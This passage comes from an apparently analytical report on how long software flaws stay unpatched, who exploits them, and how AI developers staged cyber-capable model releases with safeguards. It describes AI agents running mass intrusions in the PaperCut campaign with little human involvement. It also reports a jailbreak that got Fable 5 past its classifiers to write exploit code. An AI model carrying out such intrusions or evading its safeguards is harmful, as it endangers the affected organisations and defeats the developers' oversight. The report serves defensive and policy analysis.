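| 76 days for nine-tenths, two years for one-tenth | 199 days | 155 days |
| 30 days for nine-tenths, two years for one-tenth | 140 days | 108 days |
| 76 days for nine-tenths, one year for one-tenth | 147 days | 103 days |

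With the long tail, average exposure after a day-5 exploit rises from 121 days to 199, and the slow tenth of machines accounts for more than half of that exposure. Faster patching still reduces exposure more than a later exploit does, but by a much smaller margin if the slow machines stay slow. Bringing prompt owners down to 30 days cuts average exposure by 60 days, compared with 44 for delaying the exploit to day 63. Halving the half-life of the slow tenth alone cuts it by 53. A campaign that persuades well-run firms to patch a little sooner could therefore improve the published median while leaving most of the exposure.

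Follina, a Windows flaw, shows the same pattern in real data. Attackers were using it 30 days before it was disclosed in 2022. Qualys calculates that the average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines and accumulated about 33,000 machine-days of exposure. About 12,000 of those machine-days came before disclosure, 6,200 in the next 23 days, when organisations did most of the repairs, and 14,600 after that.

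Moody's found that sectors where more organisations had old exploited flaws also had more cyber incidents over the following two years, but it found no clear link between incidents and average repair speed. This is only a correlation across sectors, and sectors that attract attackers may differ in other ways, but it is what one would expect if attackers mostly get in through the few machines that owners leave unpatched for months.

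### When flaws arrive faster than repairs

Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that Verizon blames the rise from 32 days to 43 on organisations often having more flaws than they have time to patch. The median organisation had 50% more exploited flaws to patch than a year earlier. The data end in late 2025, before the sharp growth in AI-assisted discovery, so AI did not cause most of this increase.

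Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that in Qualys's records the median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days, but the share of cases still open on day 28 rose from 27% to 35%. The median can hold steady while more flaws stay open because it counts only finished repairs.

Abbasi, who works for Qualys, concludes that no further investment in staff, tools or process can close the gap, and that only automated repair will. The figures do not support so strong a claim, because capacity grew almost as fast as the number of cases. Cases rose by 78% in a year, and the number that organisations closed rose by 68%, from 285 million to 480 million. Some of the growth in both numbers may reflect wider scanning rather than more flaws per firm.

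*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models unrepaired flaws as a queue that newly found flaws join and staff clear at up to a fixed rate. The queue stays under control only if, on average, fewer flaws that need repair arrive than staff can fix. Otherwise it grows for as long as the imbalance lasts. Repair capacity divided by the present arrival rate gives the factor by which discovery can grow before the organisation reaches its limit. A team that can fix 100 flaws a week and receives 80 reaches that limit when discovery rises by 25%.

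Whether testers keep finding flaws faster than staff can repair them depends on how many of the flaws were already in the software and how many come from new code. Suppose a company's software contains 4,000 undiscovered flaws. Testers find 2% of them, or 80, each week, and new code adds 80 more. Staff can repair 100 a week, so no flaw waits long. Then an AI tool raises the discovery rate to 10% a week. In the first week it finds 400 flaws, and 300 of them have to wait. The weekly number falls as the old flaws run out, but the queue still grows for about 28 weeks, to about 2,450 flaws, and takes about three years to clear. If new code added 110 flaws a week instead of 80, the queue would never clear, because staff can repair only 100.

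In the first case, the company's total number of flaws falls throughout. When the queue peaks, the company has about 3,450 known and unknown flaws, down from 4,000 at the start, because its staff now repair 100 a week instead of 80. As long as the list stays secret, faster discovery leaves the company better off. An organisation that installs other companies' software is in a worse position, because most of the flaws in its queue already have a public patch and advisory, which attackers can study before the organisation installs the patch.

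Overload can also make people work on the wrong flaws. In Faghani's model, once findings arrive faster than staff can sort them, serious flaws wait behind trivial ones. At one plausible setting, when there are twice as many findings as staff can sort, the exposure from every flaw in the queue doubles. That setting and most of the model's other numbers are assumptions, so the model is more useful for explaining how overload increases exposure than for forecasting by how much.

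Faghani also simulated remedies for a network of 260 systems built around a few hubs, with flaws found eight times as fast as normal. Doubling repair capacity brought the final risk score to 0.66. Segmentation, which limits an intruder's movement between systems, brought it to 0.83, and the two together brought it to 0.62. Faster repair therefore reduced risk more than segmentation did, although the paper's abstract suggests that segmentation can do more in such networks.

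By autumn 2026, software owners had more fixes to deal with. Microsoft releases most of its security updates once a month, on "Patch Tuesday". Poireault reports that Microsoft broke its own record for the number of updates in three consecutive months. According to a headline in the same magazine on 14 October, that month's release covered more than 1,400 CVEs. In 2025, all the world's software together averaged about 4,000 a month. Microsoft bundles many fixes into one update for each product, so an owner does not have to install 1,400 separate patches. But a larger bundle takes more work to test, and a single faulty fix can hold up all the others in it.

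Owners could fix the most dangerous flaws sooner by putting them first, even without speeding up repairs overall. By Qualys's count, only 357 of the 48,172 flaws disclosed in 2025 could be attacked remotely, had working exploit code and were being used by attackers. Current practice gives dangerous flaws little priority. The organisations that Moody's studied fixed exploited flaws only 20 days sooner than other flaws. In Edgescan's 2024 data, serious flaws with a high predicted chance of exploitation took an average of 116 days to fix, compared with 109 days for those with a low chance. Prioritising has a limit, however, because an owner who waits for proof that attackers are using a flaw may act too late.

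## Who attacks during the interval, and what does it cost?

Spies, and the companies that sell them spyware, make up most of the identified attackers who use a flaw before its patch exists. Criminals usually start using it later, often within days of disclosure, and automated programs keep trying it for years. Later attacks sometimes do more harm than the first ones. NotPetya, which the White House called the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, began 105 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that helped it spread.

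### Who arrives when

The best public evidence on who uses zero-days comes from Google. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 flaws that attackers used in 2025 before a patch was available, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Google linked only 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*.

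| Attacker | Flaws in 2025 | Share of the 42 | Share of all 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware vendors and their customers | 18 | 43% | 20% |
| State espionage groups | 15 | 36% | 17% |
| Criminals after money | 9 | 21% | 10% |
| Nobody identified | 48 | – | 53% |

The first two rows each include three flaws that Google marks only as "likely", as SecurityWeek notes. Google linked more flaws to spyware vendors than to state groups for the first time, but the difference is only three flaws, and 48 are unassigned. An attack on a phone often needs three or more flaws used in sequence, so one spyware product can add several to the count. State groups may also be undercounted, because about half of the zero-days Google traced to them were in network and security equipment, where intrusions are hard to detect. The yearly figures also fluctuate. Google traced 12 zero-days to China-linked groups in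 2023, five in 2024 and at least 10 in 2025.

Other counts leave even more attacks unattributed. VulnCheck's figures for 2025 imply about 256 early attacks, nearly three times Google's total, partly because VulnCheck counts from the CVE entry rather than the patch. Google's 42 attributions would cover about one in six of those. Skilled attackers can also remain unidentified after someone detects their attacks. The Record reports that Amazon found an "advanced" attacker using undisclosed flaws in Cisco and Citrix products in 2025 but did not attribute the campaign to any country or criminal group.

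Google knows of only two zero-days in 2025 that led to ransomware, so ransomware gangs that break in through a software flaw probably rely mostly on published ones. They can exploit these flaws quickly. In February 2024, the security company Sophos saw ransomware attacks through a flaw in ScreenConnect, a remote-support program, within four days of the flaw's disclosure.

This pattern has exceptions. Cisco disclosed a serious firewall-management flaw on 4 March 2026, but AWS, Amazon's cloud business, traced activity probably connected with the Interlock ransomware gang back to 26 January, 37 days earlier. State groups also attack flaws that are already public. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reports that China-linked groups tried to exploit the React2Shell flaw within hours of its disclosure on 3 December 2025. Charrier and colleagues think such groups now share exploits with one another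 sooner than before.

The last wave of attacks takes little skill. Adobe patched a flaw in Magento, its software for online shops, on 9 September 2025, and Akamai saw attacks rise sharply after somebody published an exploit on 22 October. Attackers keep using old flaws because trying them takes almost no effort. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *Command Injection Exploit For PHPUnit before 4.8.28 and 5.x before 5.6.3* describes attacks on a flaw in a testing tool that has a CVE number from 2017. The FBI and CISA were still warning in 2024 about malware that used this flaw.

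### EternalBlue: three governments, one flaw

Microsoft patched the flaw exploited by EternalBlue, a secret National Security Agency hacking tool, on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April. WannaCry struck on 12 May, 59 days after the patch, and NotPetya followed on 27 June. The American and British governments blame North Korea for WannaCry and Russian military intelligence for NotPetya.

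If half of the remaining unpatched machines had received this patch every 87 days, the Moody's median pace, 62% would still have lacked it when WannaCry struck and 43% when NotPetya did. With a half-life of 30 days, the shares would have been 26% and 9%. Both programs spread on their own between computers, so each patch also left them fewer machines to spread from.

WannaCry disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. The National Audit Office found that all the infected health organisations had been running unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. The health department later estimated the cost at £92 million, of which £72 million went on restoring computer systems after the attack. The damage could have been far worse if Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, had not halted the spread on the first day by registering a web address that WannaCry checked before going further.

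NotPetya cost much more. When the US Justice Department charged six Russian officers in 2020, it put the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. A White House assessment, which former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to *Wired*, put the total at more than $10 billion. NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords, so one unpatched computer endangered patched ones on the same network. A count of exposed machine-days omits this risk because it includes only unpatched machines.

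### PaperCut: 440 servers in two days

PaperCut makes software that schools and offices use to manage printers. It released emergency patches for two flaws on 27 August 2026, after attacks on them had begun, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. Four days later, someone set AI agents to work on the same flaws. GreyNoise, which studies attackers through decoy machines, reconstructed the campaign almost minute by minute and describes the person or group behind it as probably Russian-speaking.

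| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker opens an empty workspace |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in, at a server in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The main campaign starts: 11 organisations in 26 seconds, 78 in the first hour |
| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 servers |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in; at least 440 servers in total |

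The first break-in took just under four hours, and the whole campaign took 49. GreyNoise identified 395 organisations, in 48 countries, among the owners of the 440 servers, but could not identify the rest. Patching within four days would have kept this attacker out, but a firm could have met a two-week patching deadline and still had its server broken into.

Early accounts of such a campaign can easily be wrong about which model was used. The agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents, but used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Codex was only the harness, the software that connects a model to tools and returns the results to it. Refusals built into OpenAI's own models therefore could not have stopped the attack.

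GreyNoise told SC Media that the "overwhelming majority" of tasks ran without human involvement. But the attacker chose the product and built a test network, and 80 minutes in, the log shows a request for permission to continue. The agents did not reliably follow instructions. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, yet GreyNoise's table of victims lists 20 servers in eight of them, including nine in South Africa.

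The agents collected passwords or other credentials from 280 servers, but GreyNoise saw them gain full control of the victim's network at only 12 organisations, seven of them in education. One was an American high school, where gaining full control took seven minutes. GreyNoise attributes delays of several days between entry and full control to the attacker not following up, so some of the other victims may have avoided a full takeover for the same reason, rather than because they had good defences. Ordinary protection did help in some cases, and a filter run by the internet company Cloudflare blocked at least one attempt.

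GreyNoise does not know whether the attacker meant to steal data, install ransomware or sell the access, so nobody can yet estimate the damage. Ticong (2026) points out in *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries* that the patch closes the flaws but does not show whether an intruder has already reached other systems. A survey of remediation times would count a server patched on 3 September as repaired, even if the attacker still held the passwords.

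### PHP: millions of attempts, few known break-ins

Roughly 70% of websites whose programming language is known use PHP. In August 2026, researchers reported two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, that had been there for years. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif found one of them with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, found both independently. The discoverers and PHP's maintainers then spent two months preparing a coordinated release.

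| Date in October 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 | Amazon's decoy machines record an attempt to use the flaws |
| 20 | An anonymous forum user leaks some details |
| 21 | PHP's maintainers disclose the flaws and release patches; attempts reach the millions |
| 22 | Still no confirmed break-in |
| 23–24 | An attacker breaks into most of a group of 24 firewalls |
| 29 | First reports of successful attacks |

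Amazon does not know how the first attacker learned of the flaws, according to Poireault's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026). A leak is plausible, since many people had worked on the fix for two months. Another independent discovery is also plausible, since Calif and Wiz had each just made one. The security company OffSeq, which ran a separate set of decoys, recorded its first exploitation attempt about 16 hours before the patch (*PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026).

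*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. The dates are consistent with this, since August came before 17 October, but they do not prove it. Decoys mostly catch attackers who try machines indiscriminately, and a careful spy with a secret exploit would not have done that.

The number of attempts was a poor measure of the harm. Cloudflare saw thousands in the ten hours before disclosure, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and millions by the end of the day. Yet Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, found no confirmed break-in by 22 October. One security company had blocked 74,000 attempts and probes across more than five million WordPress sites without finding any that were compromised. On 30 October, Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against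 WordPress*, put the number of potentially affected systems on the open internet at 22.6 million and still reported no known WordPress victim.

The successful attacks were few and selective, probably because an exploit needed tailoring to each kind of target. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, describes six that GreyNoise saw and a campaign that the security company Dream uncovered. In Dream's account, the attacker started from about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed them to 240 in four countries and broke into 24. The attacker only left a way back in at 22 of these, but went on into the internal network at the other two, which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, gives the total as 25 and reports that the manufacturer confirmed attacks on a small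 number of customers.

Dream blames a Chinese group, partly because the attacker used Chinese AI models. It found traces of DeepSeek and Kimi, as well as an installed copy of Anthropic's Claude Code. The use of Chinese models is weak evidence by itself, since the PaperCut attacker, who was probably Russian-speaking, used one too. Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, also thought the campaign looked like the work of a Chinese group known for attacking firewalls and routers. In a separate case, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports signs of AI agents in a break-in at a European government body.

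CISA's deadline for federal agencies to patch was 29 October, five days after most of the firewall attacks. Amazon argues that deadlines of seven or 30 days no longer make sense for critical flaws in internet-facing systems, and that owners should measure the time in hours. Anyone still running PHP 8.1 or older cannot patch that quickly, because PHP's maintainers publish no official fix for those versions. French public bodies, the Dutch national cyber security centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could patch them, and counts of break-ins don't include that disruption.

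### What AI changes for attackers

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, uncovered a campaign that is a useful check on the PaperCut story. In May 2026, a Chinese-speaking attacker gave a DeepSeek-based agent a task, and the agent chose flaws and targets without further recorded instructions. It first examined 84 installations of one program, found one with a vulnerable version and failed to break in. It then turned to a program with about 25,000 installations in China, probed roughly 40 of them and found three vulnerable versions. Those attacks failed too, because the targets' settings prevented them.

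The same attacker succeeded by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers. Unit 42, whose employer sells protection against such attacks, says the agent failed narrowly and did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. But that analysis saves an attacker little if it doesn't lead to a break-in. The agent also exposed the attacker's own files to the internet, which is how Unit 42 came to read them.

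AI has nevertheless let small teams attack on a scale they could not have managed before. Early in 2026, an attacker using commercial AI services got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Moses, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), judged that the attacker was probably one person or a small group, doing what would once have taken a much larger and more skilled team. Carrier Management (2026) quotes Amazon's finding that the attacker "largely failed" at anything beyond the simplest routes. Amazon saw no use of a FortiGate flaw, according to CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*, so faster patching would not have prevented those break-ins.

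Within the interval, AI probably matters most in the first days after a patch. RAND's skilled developers took a median of 22 days to write an exploit, whereas the PaperCut attacker needed less than four hours to reach a first victim. This comparison overstates AI's advantage, because RAND's developers worked on secret flaws and the PaperCut attacker had a public patch and advisory to start from. Still, someone without a team of skilled developers can now attack before most machines are patched. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that attacks run largely by AI had spread from state-backed groups to ordinary criminals by that spring. In November the FBI issued a warning about ARTEX, a free program that runs AI agents for such attacks. Arete, a firm that investigates break-ins, reports that both state-backed groups and ordinary criminals use ARTEX,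 and that copies still circulate although its developer has withdrawn the original.

Cheaper attempts also change who is worth attacking. An attempt pays if the chance of success times the gain exceeds its cost. Suppose breaking into a small charity would earn $2,000 and one attempt in 50 succeeds, so each attempt is worth $40 on average. A skilled person who needs two hours at $50 an hour would lose money, but an attacker using an agent that does the work for $2 would make a profit. A bank where one attempt in 1,000 yields $1 million was already a target, because each attempt was worth $1,000 on average.

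Some known victims fit this pattern. In 2025, Anthropic caught a criminal using Claude Code in an extortion scheme that may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including emergency services and religious institutions. Of the 440 PaperCut servers, 204 were in education, 21 at charities or religious bodies and 13 at libraries or archives. But GreyNoise attributes the high share of schools to PaperCut's customer base, so the campaign is poor evidence that attackers have started seeking out small targets.

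Small organisations may also have some protection after a break-in. The attacker in Dream's account did nothing further at 22 of 24 firewalls, and the PaperCut attacker left many victims alone. Making money from access still seems to require a person, at least to choose victims and negotiate with them. If agents take over that work too, many break-ins that now require only a clean-up could end in extortion.

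### Why nobody can total the cost

A few events account for much of the damage. Suppose ordinary break-ins cost the world $1 billion a year, and once in 20 years, on average, a program like NotPetya adds $40 billion. The long-run average is then $3 billion a year. But a ten-year record has about a 60% chance of containing no such event. Even with every loss recorded correctly, the record would show an average of $1 billion a year without such an event and $5 billion with one.

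Records of the losses are also incomplete. The FBI's complaint centre recorded about $12 million in ransomware losses for 2024, but that figure leaves out lost business, wages and equipment. Many victims also report no amount or never contact the FBI. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, said one ransomware attack on a subsidiary that year cost it about $3 billion. Victims of spying may never learn of the theft, and stolen government secrets have no market price. Even simple counts can be uncertain. England's health service identified 6,912 appointments cancelled because of WannaCry but estimated that the true number was above 19,000.

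Finally, patching a flaw in time would prevent only part of the damage done through it. If 100 firms each lose $50,000 through one flaw, the loss is $5 million. But if 40 of them would otherwise have lost the same amount to stolen passwords, a timely patch would have saved only $3 million. Attackers can also move to other targets. The FortiGate attacker left well-defended networks for easier ones, so a firm that protects itself may partly shift the harm to another firm. Some of the harm done with AI may also have happened without it. Others were already attacking the PaperCut flaws when the agents started, and would probably have compromised some of the 440 servers anyway.

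## In what order have AI developers released capabilities and safeguards?

The clearest case so far of a defender-first release is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders at least 63 days before the public got any model of its class. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size in 2019, with no safeguards on the model. Since June 2026, Anthropic has announced its public and restricted versions on the same day, so vetted users now get fewer restrictions but not earlier access.

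### GPT-2: four sizes in 264 days

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions. The versions differed in their number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Date in 2019 | Size released | Days since the announcement |
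|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 0 |
| 3 May | 355 million | 78 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 187 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 264 |

Between releases, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and shared the larger sizes with outside researchers. It found people discussing misuse but no strong evidence of actual misuse. Researchers at Cornell asked readers to rate the credibility of news stories that GPT-2 had written. The three larger sizes scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, in order of size. The largest model was only slightly more convincing than the second largest, which was already public, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to release the largest.

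OpenAI also built a detector that identified the largest model's text about 95% of the time, but warned that this was not accurate enough to use alone. Suppose one article in 100 is machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of both machine-written and human-written articles. Out of 10,000 articles, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so only about one in six flagged articles would be machine-written.

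Other people could build the model too. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released their own version of the largest GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. That was 75 days before OpenAI's release, so OpenAI's delay kept a model of that size from the public for 189 days at most. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though most of them published nothing.

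The lack of misuse is weak evidence that staged release worked, because GPT-2's writing may have been too poor to be worth misusing. Each size of the model was a file that anyone could copy, so OpenAI could not have withdrawn it or added a safeguard if something worse had appeared on the forums.

OpenAI kept the next model, GPT-3, on its own servers, which let it stage the release by user and permitted use and change the rules afterwards. It opened access to applicants on 11 June 2020 and removed the waiting list 525 days later, on 18 November 2021, saying that progress on safeguards had made this possible.

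### Mythos Preview: defenders first

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it wrote that many partners had already been using Mythos Preview "for several weeks". Intervals in the table start from the announcement because Anthropic gave no exact date for the first access.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| March, probably | The first partners get Mythos Preview | – |
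| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing | 0 |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, with new cyber safeguards | 9 |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations join | 56 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes to the public and Mythos 5 to partners | 63 |
| 12 June | A US government order leads Anthropic to switch off both | 66 |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | 80 |
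| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | 85 |
| 21 August | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code | 136 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 147 |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for three levels of access | 182 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 216 |

Eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, were launch partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and offered all of them up to $100 million in usage credits in total. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software. The main safeguard at this stage was Anthropic's selection of who could use the model.

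Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and it never has. It wanted to release other models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable model, which was Opus 4.7, from Anthropic's ordinary public line, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. The trial gave Anthropic 54 days of experience with real users before it relied on such safeguards for a more dangerous model.

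The June expansion brought in power, water, healthcare and communications companies from more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so some may have started well after 2 June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) repeats a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those given access.

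The expansion brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for a place. On the day of the expansion, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number was only 200,000, the programme had reached 0.1% of them. Far more machines could benefit, because a partner such as Microsoft can write a patch for everyone who uses its software.

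### Fable 5: the first general release

Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, was the first generally available model of the Mythos class. If the partners' "several weeks" means three weeks, the first partners had had access to Mythos Preview for 84 days when Fable 5 was released.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. On 9 June, it called its own safeguards "robust enough for a general release". It had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch, so they may have improved quickly. Another likely explanation is that Anthropic accepted less precise safeguards. On 2 June it was looking for safeguards that were both strong and precise, but a week later it acknowledged that Fable 5's would sometimes block harmless requests.

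Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When they flag a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

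The cyber classifiers do not cover everything to do with security. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

| Kind of request | Example | Fable 5's response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Blocks |
| High-risk, with legitimate uses | Developing an exploit, testing a network by breaking into it | Blocks |
| Low-risk, with legitimate uses | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allows many, blocks a large fraction |
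| Harmless | Fixing a known flaw, installing patches | Allows, apart from errors |

Blocking exploit development matters most in the first days after a patch. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But the classifiers that block exploit development also stop a hospital's security team from testing whether an exploit would work on its own network. Anthropic planned to block such work until it could better limit access to people it could trust.

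Fable 5 is also meant to refuse to find flaws that other widely available models cannot find. The set of flaws this covers will change as other models improve, even if Fable 5 stays the same. If a competitor's public model becomes able to find a certain kind of flaw, Anthropic no longer has the same reason to stop Fable 5 from finding it, and has a reason to let defenders use Fable 5 for that work.

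The general release gave the public fewer capabilities than the partners had. People could use Fable 5 to write software or analyse data, but Anthropic reported that its classifiers prevented any progress on offensive hacking in tests that did not try to evade them. The defenders' head start in cyber work therefore continued after 9 June, for as long as the classifiers worked and no other developer offered the same ability.

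### Recalled after three days

On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the ban the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

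The cause was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a launch partner in Project Glasswing, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Before launch, outside testers in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a range of harmful abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

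According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new, although it showed that the classifiers had missed something they were supposed to catch. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but this comparison is its best evidence, and others could repeat it.

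The government lifted its controls 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained another classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary coding work more often. Eighteen days is shorter than the 43 days that organisations in Verizon's data typically take to patch an exploited flaw. When Anthropic changes a safeguard on a hosted model, the change also covers every user of that model without anyone having to install it.

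When access returned, defenders again got it first. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026), and the public got Fable 5 back five days later. But the first group included only American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners at home and abroad. Some foreign defenders, who had been in the programme since spring, could therefore use Fable 5 before they got Mythos 5 back.

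### The same model with two sets of permissions

Through the summer, Anthropic looked for ways to make the restricted abilities more widely available without giving people direct control of the model. From 21 August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code through Claude Security. Customers get a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask the model for an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the risk is much lower when users can receive only specific outputs.

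That is probably right for code that only one company uses. It is less certain for open-source components that thousands of companies share, because a list of flaws in those would help an attacker as much as a patch does. The attacker could then write the exploit by hand or with a different model.

Anthropic released each of the next two generations as a pair of models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the September pair as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, initially limited to a set of US organisations, according to tbreak (2026).

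Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in the same arrangement on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When the safeguards on Fable 5.2 flag a cyber request, Opus 4.8 normally answers it. Vetted users apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels: Defense Access, Red Team Access (a red team tests a system by attacking it with its owner's permission) and Specialized Access. Members of Project Glasswing move to Specialized Access. Anthropic says independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for Defense Access. In April, by contrast, Anthropic chose most participants itself, and nearly all were organisations.

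Anthropic's test results show why it needs safeguards on more than its top model. *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, a cheaper model from the ordinary public line, scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Opus 5.5 was available by 6 October, so within 35 days an ordinary model had overtaken one that Anthropic had reserved for vetted users. Mythos 5.2 then scored 76.3%. The Cyber Verification Program therefore covers Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

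### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI launched a vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing. It released the programme together with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its own safety rules. The Machine Herald (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users got the model with classifiers monitoring for cyber-related activity, people who passed an identity check got extra features for defensive work, and a third group could join only by invitation.

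OpenAI thus released the model to its paying customers with safeguards and relaxed them for people it had vetted, whereas Anthropic began with vetted people and added the public later. OpenAI's order gets the model to ordinary users sooner and lets far more defenders apply, but it gives defenders no period when the public lacks the model. Preventing misuse therefore depends on the classifiers working from the first day.

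OpenAI next trained GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.4 for defenders, and offered it only to customers in the highest tiers of its Trusted Access programme, according to Slavina's *Advanced cybersecurity workflows unlocked in top Trusted Access tiers for OpenAI clients*. GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber have followed. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access, with tiers named Blue and Red. Under the earlier name, an organisation that applied had to identify itself, explain how it planned to use the access and accept an additional contract, according to OpenAI's application form.

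A writer at AppSec Santa (2026) describes hitting one of Claude's blocks in the morning and getting approval from Anthropic's vetting programme that afternoon. If that is typical, legitimate researchers lose little time. But a check that takes a few hours can establish little beyond a person's identity and profession, and someone using a stolen account might also pass it.

Google has mostly kept its security agents in-house and shared their results. Big Sleep, an agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, searches for flaws, which Google reports to the software's maintainers. CodeMender writes patches, and at first Google's researchers reviewed them before submitting them. When Google announced CodeMender in October 2025, it had already contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects. Google did offer an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1, to selected organisations for research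 in April 2025. Like Big Sleep and CodeMender, Claude Security gives people findings and patches instead of the model, but its customers choose what to scan.

### When anyone can download the model

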